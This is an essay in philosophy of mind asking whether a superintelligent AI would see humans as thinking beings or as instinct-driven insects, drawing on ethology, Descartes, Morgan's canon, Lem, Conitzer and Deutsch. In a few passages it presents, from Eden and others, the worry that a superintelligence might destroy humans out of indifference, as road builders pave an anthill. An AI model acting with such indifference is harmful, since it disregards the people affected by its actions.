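# Whether a superintelligent AI would regard humans as thinking beings or as instinct-driven organisms like insects

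## What the question asks, and what counts as thinking

Whether a superintelligent AI would regard humans as thinking beings is a question in the philosophy of mind and the study of advanced AI. People usually pose it as a comparison in which humans are to the AI roughly what insects are to humans. Most people believe that they themselves think, while ants and wasps follow inherited routines. A far more intelligent system might use a different standard for thinking and classify humans as instinct-driven too.

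People compared themselves with superior beings before computers existed. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay for general readers from Oxford University Press, describes beings as far above the smartest human as that person is above a worm, and asks what they would think of us. The essay notes that people used to imagine such beings as gods, angels or extraterrestrials.

The comparison raises three separate questions. The first is whether a superintelligent AI would model humans as having beliefs and reasons or only as responding to triggers. The second is whether that model would be correct, and the third is how the AI would then treat us. An answer to one of these settles less about the others than it seems to, because a model can predict well and still leave something out. An insurer can forecast how many drivers will crash next year without considering any driver's reasons,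 but a good forecast does not show that the drivers had none.

The best-known version of the insect comparison concerns only treatment. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) presents the worry that superintelligent beings might hesitate over a city of humans no more than we hesitate to build a motorway over an anthill. The road builders have not judged whether ants can think. They want a road, and would probably want it just as much if someone proved that ants do simple arithmetic. A reply to the worry can also miss the other two questions. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) calls the fear that an advanced AI would treat us like insects a "common anthropomorphic projection", and observes that the tiny-brained bee supports much of life on earth, so low intelligence does not mean low usefulness. That may be a reason to keep bees alive, but it leaves open whether they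 think.

### Superintelligence: speed and quality

The usual meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) applied the word to an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition repeated in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018). Those domains presumably include predicting and dealing with people, so a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be good at anticipating human behaviour more or less by definition. The definition leaves open whether it would do so by treating people as thinking beings or as instinct-driven organisms.

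Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. They describe a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They stress that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, so it could be wrong about humans.

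Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote Bostrom's distinction between a speed superintelligence, which does everything a human intellect can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". (Bostrom also describes a collective form, made up of many smaller intellects.) The case for speed starts from hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. If thought sped up by the same factor, the machine could do almost four months of thinking in one second of our time. The full speedup probably wouldn't carry over, since brains do far more in parallel than processors do, but even a much smaller one would make the outside world seem very slow to the machine. Quality is harder to define. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group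 guide to Bostrom's book, explains it by analogy with the gap between other animals and humans. An earlier short essay by Bostrom, also titled *Superintelligence* (2009), suggested that qualitative advantages might matter more than processing power but be harder to predict.

The insect comparison requires a difference in the quality of thought, not just its speed. Someone who thought ten thousand times faster than their neighbours would find them unbearably slow, but would still recognise what they were doing when they planned a holiday. As far as anyone can tell, an ant that thought ten thousand times faster would still not learn geometry. An AI's speed might still distort its judgement of humans, but that is a separate claim about the AI's perception and needs its own evidence.

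### Instinct

An instinct is a largely unlearned pattern of behaviour set off by particular triggers. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, use the fixed action pattern as their simplest example, a term they associate above all with the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Lorenz described it as a complex sequence that starts in response to a trigger, takes much the same form every time and in every member of the species, and does not depend on experience. Once started, it tends to run to the end.

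Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen worked out the standard case with greylag geese in the 1930s. When an egg lies a little way outside the nest, the brooding goose fixes her eyes on it, stretches out her neck, places the underside of her bill beyond the egg and draws it back towards her, moving her bill from side to side so that the egg does not roll away. It looks like a mother rescuing her egg. But if the experimenter removes the egg halfway through, she goes on drawing her empty bill back to the nest, without the sideways corrections, which depended on the feel of the egg. Geese also make this movement for other objects, provided they are smooth and roundish and lie in about the right place.

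Sometimes an instinctive behaviour occurs without its trigger. Lorenz kept a hand-reared starling that acted out hunting an insect when there was none in the room. It moved its eyes as if following one, flew up, snapped, returned to its perch and made the movements starlings use to kill prey.

The goose's egg retrieval has a flexible part (the steering) as well as a rigid one, so instinctive behaviour can still respond to circumstances. The rigidity showed only when somebody took the egg away. An observer who never did that could credit the goose with a purpose and still predict her behaviour well. The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more famous example of the same kind, and Douglas HofstadterHofstadter's word "sphexish", for routines that only look intelligent, comes from its name. Instinct is a property of particular behaviours rather than of whole species. Humans have instincts too, so finding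 some in us would not by itself show that we are like insects.

### Sapience and sentience

Thinking is also distinct from feeling. Sapience is the capacity to reason, understand and judge, while sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A newborn baby very probably feels hunger and pain well before it can weigh reasons, so it is probably sentient with little or no sapience. A superintelligence may have sapience without sentience. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the system is conscious, and *AI as IA* (2025) quotes his later remark that the definition is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. A system that out-reasoned everybody could therefore qualify as superintelligent without feeling anything.

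The distinction applies both to humans and to the AI judging them. Saying that humans would look like insects might mean that we would seem not to reason or that we would seem not to feel, and these claims need different evidence. On many ethical views, sentience, more than sapience, gives a being moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. On those views, an AI could judge us poor reasoners without having settled whether it may hurt us. The Oxford University Press essay argues that a superintelligence could reliably benefit creatures like us only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have pleasant or distressing experiences. The essay also allows for a machine that is extremely efficient at getting what it wants but has no conscious goals or plans. Such a machine might predict our behavior without having any opinion of us.

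### What would count as evidence of thinking

Here, a thinking being is one that acts on reasons, can revise them, and can deal with situations that nothing prepared it for. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several ways to identify such a being, but they do not all detect the same thing.

The oldest test for thinking that is still useful dates from 1637. In *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes argued that we could never tell a machine with the organs and shape of an ape from a real ape, but that two tests would expose a machine in human shape. One of them is language. The machine might say words when touched, asking what we wanted if touched in one place and crying out that it was hurt if touched in another. But it could not arrange words in different ways to reply to whatever was said in its presence, as even the dullest human can. Descartes argued that anatomy does not explain this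 ability, since magpies and parrots have the organs for speech but do not converse, while people born deaf and mute lack the use of those organs but invent signs.

The other test is general competence. Machines might do many things as well as we do or better, but they would fail at others, and those failures would show that they acted "solely from the disposition of their organs" and without knowledge. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. A mechanism, he argued, needs a separate arrangement for each action, and no machine could hold enough arrangements for everything that happens in life. Outdoing us at a single task, as a clock does at keeping time, is therefore no proof of a mind. He applied both tests to animals, concluded that they have no reason at all, and ended by warning against supposing that we have no more to hope for after death than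 "flies and ants".

Short conversations were never a hard test of whether a machine thinks. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recount that A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot that picked its replies from a long list of canned answers, won a yearly prize for humanlike conversation three times. Its inventor explained this by saying that people, too, are mindless robots who "merely regurgitate canned answers". Today's language models can reply to the point on nearly any subject, which Descartes said no machine could do. Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to match a person in everything. Either some machines think, or apt speech is weaker evidence of thought than Descartes believed. A superintelligence, which would know from its own workings what machinery can do, might well favor the second explanation.

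The competence test has a different weakness, because what counts as "every occasion" depends on who draws up the list. Human reason looks universal when measured against the occasions that arise in a human life. Bostrom, in a passage that Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* reproduces, speculates that the human cortex is so badly suited to philosophy that our best philosophers resemble dogs walking on their hind legs. An observer with a longer list might see us as Descartes saw the clock. But a clock can do only one task, while humans have kept taking on tasks their ancestors never met, so even if human reason is not universal, it is far from needing a separate arrangement for each action.

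A more direct test of whether a creature acts on reasons is to take the reason away and see whether the behaviour stops. A man carrying an umbrella because of the forecast leaves it at home when he learns that the forecast was for another city. The goose keeps making the pulling movement after her egg is gone. Stopping is not enough to show that something acts on reasons, because a thermostat also stops heating a room once it is warm. The man differs from the thermostat in the range of things that could change his mind, including a remark, a calculation or an argument he has never heard before.

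A further criterion is thinking about one's own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition. The evidence for it is behaviour that varies with the thinker's own uncertainty. Researchers trained a bottlenose dolphin to touch one paddle for a high tone and another for a lower one, then added a third paddle that let it decline the trial. The dolphin sometimes declined when the pitches were hard to tell apart. It may have been aware of its doubt, or it may have learned which tones seldom earned a reward, and it would touch the paddle in either case. Humans offer much richer evidence, since they can explain why they are unsure and try to find out.

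The last criterion is open-ended learning, the capacity to keep producing and mastering new things without reaching a ceiling. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it formally in terms of novelty and learnability. In their definition, an observer has seen everything a system produced up to time *t* and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time *T*. The output is novel if, with *t* fixed, the prediction error keeps growing as *T* gets later. It is learnable if, with *T* fixed, the error falls as the observer sees more of the history. Random noise isn't learnable, and a looping tape isn't novel. Human science and art are both novel and learnable to a human observer. Whether something counts as open-ended therefore depends on the observer, as the other criteria also do, though less explicitly. An observer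 who could have predicted the whole course of human science from its first century would find nothing novel in the rest.

### Morgan's canon, applied from above

Scientists have a rule for judging minds that seem simpler than their own, called Morgan's canon after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who formulated it in the 1890s. Under this rule, scientists should never explain an animal's activity by higher psychological processes if lower ones can fairly account for it. Morgan's example was his terrier Tony, who could open a garden gate. Morgan had watched Tony's many fumbling attempts, which showed that trial and error was enough to explain the trick. Visitors who saw only the finished trick might have taken it for insight.

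A superintelligence could watch us as Morgan watched Tony. If it had the record of a mathematician's whole schooling, including every false start and copied method, the finished proof might look less like insight to it than to the rest of us. Instinct would be a candidate for the lower process. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that humans have "reasoning instincts", which make certain inferences come as naturally to us as web-spinning does to a spider.

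It is much less clear whether the canon would then count against us. Morgan's scale ranks psychological processes, so a complete account of a person's neurons would not be a "lower" explanation in his sense. If it were, the same argument would imply that the superintelligence doesn't reason either, since it also runs on some mechanism. The lower process must also be enough to explain the behavior, so habit and association would have to account for people's answers to questions that nobody has asked before, which is a demanding standard. Morgan added that complex interpretations are acceptable where a species has given independent signs of high intelligence.

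A superintelligent AI might have faculties above reasoning, which would make reasoning one of the lower processes. Under the canon, it should then explain us as creatures that merely reason, without crediting us with its own higher faculties. It would rank us below itself, but it would still see us as reasoning creatures rather than as insects.

The rule has known faults, and a greater distance between observer and observed might make them worse. Critics complain that nobody has defined the scale of higher and lower in a way that an experimenter could use, and some would drop the rule and follow the evidence in each case. The canon also guards only against seeing too much mind, so it would not correct an observer inclined to see too little. A very different mind might not sort behaviour on our scale at all. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence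 that humans must form deep models of other agents because they take in and give out information slowly, and that machines that exchange information much faster may never need such coarse abstractions. They reply that training on human data does seem to give models at least some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

People have taken five positions on the question. The first is that humans would look to a superintelligence much as insects or plants look to us. The second is that humans crossed a threshold that insects did not, and any competent observer would notice. The third is that a superintelligence would find both mechanical processes and thought in us. The fourth is that its conclusion would depend on its own models and purposes. The fifth is that it would recognize that we think but would not necessarily value our thinking.

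## The view that humans would look like insects to it

On this view, a superintelligence would see human reasoning roughly the way people see an ant following a trail, as a routine that works well in its usual surroundings but involves no thought. Most of the well-known texts that seem to say this make a different point, so the argument has to be pieced together.

### Where the comparison comes from

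In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that machines more intelligent than humans would bring a change as radical as the one that separates humans from "the lower animals". Vinge argued that animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which requires each variant to be tried out in the real world. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can test possible solutions in their heads. Machines would run such tests even faster.

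That mechanism groups humans with machines, since both simulate the world and most animals hardly do. Vinge knew that speed alone would not produce the gap he described. He called a human-like mind on faster hardware "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's life would add up to any human insight. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in some deeper way, but admitted that it was hard to say precisely how. His animal examples are dogs, rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, not insects, and most people think that a dog or a chimpanzee does at least some thinking.

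One of Vinge's remarks comes closer to the insect view. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because within some thousands of years it would only be repeating itself, like a loop of tape. No human lives that long, but a machine that had read the diaries of several million people might notice similar repetition across lives, with the same quarrels and excuses recurring at about the same ages. It would also notice that humans do not only repeat themselves, since people in 1900 knew a great deal that nobody had known in 1600.

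The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had already written in the voice of a superior mind in *Imaginary Magnitude*. The book includes "Golem XIV", which is presented as a volume of lectures from 2047. In the story, the US military has spent $276 billion on computers that were meant to be master strategists but became philosophers. It lends one of them, Golem XIV, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the machine gives people lectures about humanity.

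Lem's invented foreword compares early computers, rather than humans, to insects. An insect is born with a complete set of instincts and obeys them, while a human has to learn how to behave and can later change what he or she has learned. The early computers in the story behaved like insects because they could not question or modify their programs. By this standard humans are in the same category as Golem, since both can change how they behave.

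Golem studies people somewhat as an entomologist studies beetles, with more interest in the species than in individuals. It can model the person it is talking to and predict what that person will think and say a good while later. It declares that Dostoevsky's work reduces to two rings of an algebra of conflict.

In the inaugural lecture, Golem describes humans as deficient, transitional creatures who, like all organisms, exist only because a genetic code needs carriers. But its reason for this low opinion is nearly the opposite of the insect view. Golem argues that evolution left humans without the instructions other animals inherit, and that an intelligent being must do for itself, at its own risk, what an animal does on orders. People filled the gap by inventing cultures, which they credited to gods and spirits. They had "more freedom than Intelligence", while an insect, on this account,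 has neither. Golem also says that its own thoughts usually surprise it when they come back to it from human minds. Commenting on the book, Lem said he shared many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man, but not its view that human emotions are redundant.

The anthill analogy is part of the public debate on AI risk. The version with the motorway comes from Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, cites an account of a 2016 talk by the writer Sam Harris for the ant analogy. Eden uses the anthill to explain how a machine without malice could still be deadly, and he adds that indifference may grow with the gap in intelligence. His other examples are pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, and the sea mink, which hunters wiped out without intending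 to. Few people would say that a pig has only reflexes and no mind. If humans can be this indifferent to an animal they credit with a mind, indifference is poor evidence of whether someone believes another creature has one.

An earlier use of ants is milder. A contributor to *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* granted that we may be "as ants" to later intelligences, and still expected us to predict some of what they do. (James Lovelock's comparison of humans with plants rests on speed, and is a different argument.)

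### The argument in steps

Together these texts suggest the following argument, though none of the passages above draws its conclusion.

1. Minds differ in capability along a scale.
2. People deny thought to creatures far enough below them on that scale.
3. A superintelligence could stand as far above people as people stand above insects.
4. So a superintelligence would deny thought to people.

The second step is where the argument runs into difficulty, because people might deny thought to insects for either of two reasons. They might do so because insects are so much less capable than they are. If a large enough gap in capability is all it takes, a sufficiently capable machine would deny thought to us whatever we were like. Or people might deny it because of specific things they think insects cannot do, such as drop a plan when the reason for it has gone. In that case the observer's own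 capability doesn't matter, and a machine would have to check whether we have those abilities, however far it surpassed us.

Actual judgements seem to fit the second explanation better. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, yet people deny that it thinks. It is far below us overall only in the sense that it can cope with a much narrower range of situations, and that range is already one of the abilities in question. Descartes denied reason to apes as firmly as to flies. Many people now disagree with him about apes. The distance between humans and apes has hardly changed since 1637, but people have watched apes more carefully. Lorenz and Tinbergen discovered the rigid part of a goose's egg retrieval by taking away her egg, and they did not need to know how much more intelligent they were than the goose to do so.

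The size of the gap in intelligence would also be a bad reason to regard humans as unthinking. In Lem's story, some of the scientists rank another machine, Honest Annie, above Golem, just as they rank Golem above humans. If a large enough gap made the lesser mind unthinking, switching on a sufficiently superior Annie would have made Golem unthinking without changing anything in Golem. The same could happen to any superintelligence once somebody built a better one. A superintelligence that understood this would probably not use the size of the gap as its test.

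Most people who are sure that ants don't think have never looked into the matter, and they probably judge largely by the ant's smallness and strangeness. If this is the basis for expecting a superintelligence to see humans as insects, it supports only the prediction that a superintelligence would judge us just as lazily. But a system that exceeds us in virtually all domains would presumably be better than we are at finding out what other creatures can do.

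The argument is stronger if its second step specifies a particular ability. Suppose a superintelligence has an ability that we lack, as ants lack the ability to follow a proof, and regards it as essential to thinking. It would then class us with ants, for the same sort of reason that we class ants as instinct-driven.

### A gap in concepts

Conitzer offers the best support for this version, although he is writing about whether people could give sensible instructions to a superintelligence at all. He expects that it would have options no human could have dreamed of, so no human can give an example of one. Instead, he imagines that ants have got humans to serve them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans, who are meant to do what the ants want as the ants' own concepts define it.

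In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They never develop a theory of infectious disease, and when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans do not know what to do or even whether they should respond. In the second memoir, killing an anteater beside a colony gives the humans deep satisfaction, so they farm anteaters to have more to kill. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, and no one could explain it to them afterwards, because an ant cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

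Conitzer then considers restrictions on how humans may help the ants. If humans may study the world but act for the ants only in the old ways, they identify a deadly fungus and watch the colonies collapse. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain what an infection is. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal.

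The last two memoirs give the humans more freedom. In one, they may do anything that leaves the anthill alone, so they cover Mars with laboratories and use other planets to protect the ants, which do not know what a planet is. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand the options would be different creatures.

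Even with more time, ants could not make a request that involved disease, farming or planets. If we were in the same position relative to a superintelligence, what mattered most to it might be missing from everything we say and want, and our most ambitious plans might seem to it as limited in scope as an ant following a trail.

That would justify ranking us very low, but it is a weaker reason to deny that we think. Fourteenth-century European doctors knew no more about what caused the plague than Conitzer's ants know about the fungus, but they were still thinking beings who lacked a concept. Unlike the ants, they could have been taught it, so the analogy depends on whether there are things humans could never learn. The physicist David Deutsch holds that we can understand anything intelligible, in which case the analogy fails. Conitzer thinks it fairly plausible that language, culture and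 help from AI could carry human understanding much further, but he sees no reason to be confident that we could come to understand everything important. His evidence is quantum physics, of which people still have no good intuitive grasp after a century. But the example also seems to count against the analogy, since people found the theory themselves, can calculate with it and are puzzled by it, and ants do none of these things.

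The humans in the memoirs also consistently treat ants as creatures that want things, and the Council exists to find out what the ants want. Conitzer stipulates that the humans serve the ants, so we can infer little from this about how an indifferent observer would describe us. But it does show that an observer can explain a creature's behavior by its wants even when the observer's concepts are far beyond the creature's.

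Present language models may offer a way to look for a gap of this kind. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether such models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They separate this from milder kinds of strangeness, such as an idea that no human would have thought of but that humans can understand once they hear it. Their formal argument starts from the fact that every human description is a finite string of symbols, so all descriptions could in principle be listed. If an idealised model has infinitely many internal states, and every set of those states is a possible property, then no list can contain all the properties. Most of them therefore have no description.

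The count does not show that trained models use any of the indescribable properties. Pierucci and colleagues point out that whether they do is an empirical question. The count also applies to any mind that describes things in finite strings, including a superintelligence, so it does not show that one mind is superior to another.

Lem imagined a very wide but not absolute gap between Golem and humans. A mock encyclopedia in the same book describes the higher languages that Golem uses, and estimates that one sentence in them would take about 135 years to say in a human language. Every such sentence has a human equivalent in principle, but no listener would live to hear all of it. People would be short of time and memory, which is a serious handicap but a different one from the ant's.

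### Whether minds fall on one scale

The first and third steps of the argument assume a single scale of minds. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and skill at one kind of task often predicts little about skill at another, so any overall score depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose one creature scores 9 out of 10 at navigation and 1 at language, while another scores 2 and 8. If navigation gets 70 per cent of the weight, the first creature wins by 6.6 to 3.8, but if language gets 70 per cent, the second wins by 6.2 to 3.4. Nothing about the creatures determines which weights are right. Pierucci and colleagues report that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI,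 also holds that machine and human intelligence do not share a single scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and below human level at others, with errors that few humans would make. Critics of image-recognition software have inferred that it understands nothing, because changes to a picture too slight for a person to see can make it mislabel an obvious object. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody takes this as evidence that people lack general intelligence. A machine immune to human illusions and fallacies could make the critics' mistake about humans, treating one ridiculous error as proof that they don't think.

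The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), had earlier argued for a wider audience against ranking minds on a single scale. He challenges the reader to put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no human could do. Kelly also questions whether the limit of intelligence is as far above us as we are above an ant, and asks why we could not already be at the maximum or close to it. Conitzer considers a similar suggestion and finds it implausible, given how recently humans appeared. He seems to be right, since it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had reached the maximum almost as soon as it produced a species that could consider the question.

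Kelly's stronger point is that every design involves trade-offs. No single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expects no single artificial mind to be better than us at everything we do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect humans to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's.

These are predictions about which systems people will build, and they do not rule out a mind that exceeds us on every dimension at once. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to assuming such a mind. Trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed, as they are for a human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on a few hundred calories a day. A machine could use a separate specialized part for each kind of task and add hardware when it ran short. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to be something like this, a society of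 parts, some of them very competent on their own.

If a mind beat us on every dimension, it would rank above us whatever positive weights we chose. When its score aᵢ is greater than our score bᵢ on every task i, its total Σwᵢaᵢ is greater than our total Σwᵢbᵢ for any positive weights w. But the third step of the argument depends on the superintelligence being as far above us as we are above insects, and distances still depend on the weights. One could avoid choosing weights only by showing that its lead over us on each dimension is at least as large as our lead over the ant on the same dimension, and nobody has a unit for measuring such leads in something like language.

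Humans also did not have to outperform other animals at everything before denying that animals reason. Bats interpret sonar better than we do, but people who call bats creatures of instinct don't change their minds when they learn this. Even if a superintelligence outperformed us at everything, that would not show that we don't reason. A pupil who comes last in every subject may still understand the lesson, and a teacher who wanted to find out would have to ask a question the pupil had not rehearsed.

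## The view that humans crossed a threshold that insects did not

People who hold this view can accept that a superintelligence would outdo us at everything. They argue that somewhere between insects and humans, minds gained an ability that has no higher level. A superintelligence would have the same ability, with more speed and memory. It might find us slow and forgetful, but it would have no good reason to class us with ants. David Deutsch argues that this ability is explanation. Another candidate is conversation, which is easier to test.

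### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch set out the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he describes people as universal explainers, beings that can come to understand anything that can be understood. He writes that only universal laws limit what people can do with explanatory knowledge, while "parochial factors" limit every other adaptation (quoted in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*). A polar bear's fur helps it in the Arctic but would be a handicap in the Sahara, whereas people who understand how heat moves can live in either place.

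In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch divided his answer into hardware and software. The hardware part goes back to the 1930s, when Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. Computer scientists call a system with this ability Turing-complete. Deutsch says that human brains have it, so the only limits on them as hardware are speed and memory.

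People can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use it, or its technology, to speed up our own thinking. Deutsch points out in his book that people have been doing this for centuries with pencil and paper, and quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was.

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that extraterrestrials might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that we never could, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Extra memory would not help us if their brains had parts adapted to concepts that ours cannot form. Deutsch replies that any such part is itself a computer, joined to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could work out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and we could attach one to a human brain. He says a device could also do this for a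 person born without whatever part of the brain makes love possible.

The software part is less secure. Deutsch holds that there is no level above explanation, so people can in principle reach any explanation that exists. He told Patel that he couldn't prove this and that no experiment could refute it. He believes it because he considers claims of a limit to be bad explanations unless they include an account of why the limit exists. He argued that without such an account, the same reasoning would support anything, including the theory that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was reciting a prepared script.

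Deutsch does accept limits that somebody has explained, such as the fact that no general procedure can settle every mathematical question. But he does not think this would stop us understanding physics. If a law of nature contained a function *f*(*x*) whose values nobody could compute, we would lose some predictions, but we could still write the function down and study its properties.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues against Deutsch that most physicists accept quantum mechanics, his own subject, for its predictions and cannot really make sense of it. Conitzer uses the same example. Deutsch thinks quantum mechanics does make sense under the interpretation in which every possible outcome happens in some world, but many physicists disagree. Their disagreement is some evidence that understanding can lag far behind calculation, though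 a century is not long enough to show that it will never catch up.

### Which side of the line animals are on

Deutsch's threshold excludes every other animal we know of, not just insects. Patel asked him about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to have guessed how the door works and tested the guess. Deutsch replied that inherited programs can be sophisticated enough to cope with places an animal has never seen. A wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest has to avoid the trees. The knowledge that lets it do so is in its genes, and another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances.

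Deutsch illustrates what such a program lacks with a dog stuck in a bush. The dog shakes itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making things worse briefly to get out. He adds that a dog could easily have inherited that trick too, if its ancestors had needed it often enough. He thinks telling a story round a campfire takes much less sophisticated programming than hunting, but it requires creativity, and no animal does it.

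A superintelligence might say of us what Deutsch says of the wolf, that another human with the same brain in the same circumstances would have done the same. That may well be true, but predicting a new idea is harder than predicting a turn round a tree. Deutsch told Patel that nothing less than a general intelligence could have anticipated the idea of the smartphone. Similarly, an observer in 1850 who wanted to predict what Darwin would publish nine years later would have needed the theory of natural selection, and would have had to see that Darwin's evidence supported it. Such an observer would already be treating Darwin as somebody with reasons. (Simulating Darwin's brain neuron by neuron would be another way to make the prediction, and it wouldn't require any attention to his reasons.)

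### Whether the ant comparison is coherent

If Deutsch is right, it is unclear what it would mean for a mind to be as far above humans as humans are above ants. The theory of computing offers a parallel. A Turing machine can check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length, but a machine with a fixed number of internal states, such as a turnstile, cannot, because the number of open brackets it must count could grow without limit. This is a difference in kind, and as far as anyone knows it is the last one, since no known physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine could not.

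Complex language, mathematics and abstraction look like a jump in kind between honeybees and humans. A superintelligence could be that far above humans only if there were a second such jump, and nobody can say what it would be. On this view, an ordinary person is closer to the best possible mind than to a bee, and a superintelligence would resemble a very clever human with a huge memory, unfailing attention and the ability to think about many things at once.

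Even those advantages might help less than expected, because some problems get exponentially harder as they grow. Suppose that planning means searching through sequences of choices, with ten options at each step. Looking *d* steps ahead takes 10^*d* evaluations, so a machine with a million times our computing power could look only six steps further ahead. Better ways of discarding bad options could extend that range considerably, and they are presumably part of intelligence.

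The same argument could have misled a chimpanzee living just before humans appeared. It might have compared itself with an ant and concluded that it had crossed the only threshold that mattered, and it could not have named mathematics as what it lacked. If we lack something comparable, we probably couldn't name it either, so our inability to describe a second threshold is weak evidence against one. Deutsch's rule about unexplained limits is reasonable advice on which theories to adopt, but it doesn't establish how probable such a limit is.

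Still, no chimpanzee has actually made the argument. A creature that can ask what it is unable to understand has at least one way of finding out, and ants and chimpanzees apparently never ask. The threshold view seems easier to defend on this basis than on any claim about minds more capable than ours.

### Objections to universality

Some very simple systems are Turing-complete, and an ant's brain might be too if somebody could supply the memory and the program. In that case, the hardware part of Deutsch's argument would put ants on the human side of the threshold. The usual reply is that nobody can teach an ant to run a universal program, while people can learn to do so and invented the idea. The universality must then come from how humans learn, not from the brain's hardware. Deutsch says something similar about apes. He guesses that changing an ape's brain neuron by neuron could give it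 a fully human intellect, although he thinks it would be highly immoral to put a person into such poor hardware.

This reply treats universality as a property of learning, but Turing's result is about computation and so does not prove that kind of universality. The argument then rests on an analogy between computing and explaining. The analogy is weak because a universal computer runs whatever program it is given, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation. A person with enough paper could also work through every step of a weather forecast by hand without realising that it had anything to do with the weather. So even if we can carry out any computation, we may not be able to understand it.

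Another objection is that nothing finite is strictly universal. Turing's machine has unlimited memory, which humans lack. Deutsch grants this but relies on our ability to add external memory, such as notebooks. But a theory too large to hold in mind may be as inaccessible to us as one our minds are not built to understand. Brains may also have built-in features, such as an inborn grammar or fixed ways of perceiving space, that extra memory would not change. If one of these gave us a blind spot, we might never learn that we needed a device to correct it.

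Deutsch illustrates universality with number systems, but they also show its limits. Roman numerals run out of symbols for very large numbers, while ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number. That is a real advance, but the system still needs something extra for fractions, and mathematicians have kept inventing new kinds of number since. A system can be universal within one domain without covering others, and its users may not notice. The same objections apply to a superintelligence, which would also be finite and might have its own blind spots. These objections weaken the claim that humans are universal, but they don't show that humans are like insects.

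Patel's main objection was that people differ greatly in what they can learn. He cited a survey of adult literacy that put 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level, which he described as being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If these people could never understand quantum computing, then some humans are not universal explainers. Deutsch answered that brain damage does set hardware limits for some people, but that a group this large must be limited by software, by which he means what people have learned, what they want and the culture they think in. His colleague Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

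Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some trait that leads parents to unknowingly treat them alike. That is possible, but nobody has identified the trait, and by Deutsch's own standard an unidentified cause explains little.

The threshold view probably holds without his answer. Somebody who can't add up a deposit slip can still explain why they were late for work, and can change their plans when they hear the bus isn't coming. That is enough to make them a thinking being, whether or not they could ever learn quantum computing. But the variation among people does cast doubt on the claim that the ability to explain is all or nothing. If people differ in how much they can explain, the differences may continue above the most gifted human, and a superintelligence might be better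 at explaining than any human in the same way that Einstein was better at it than most of us.

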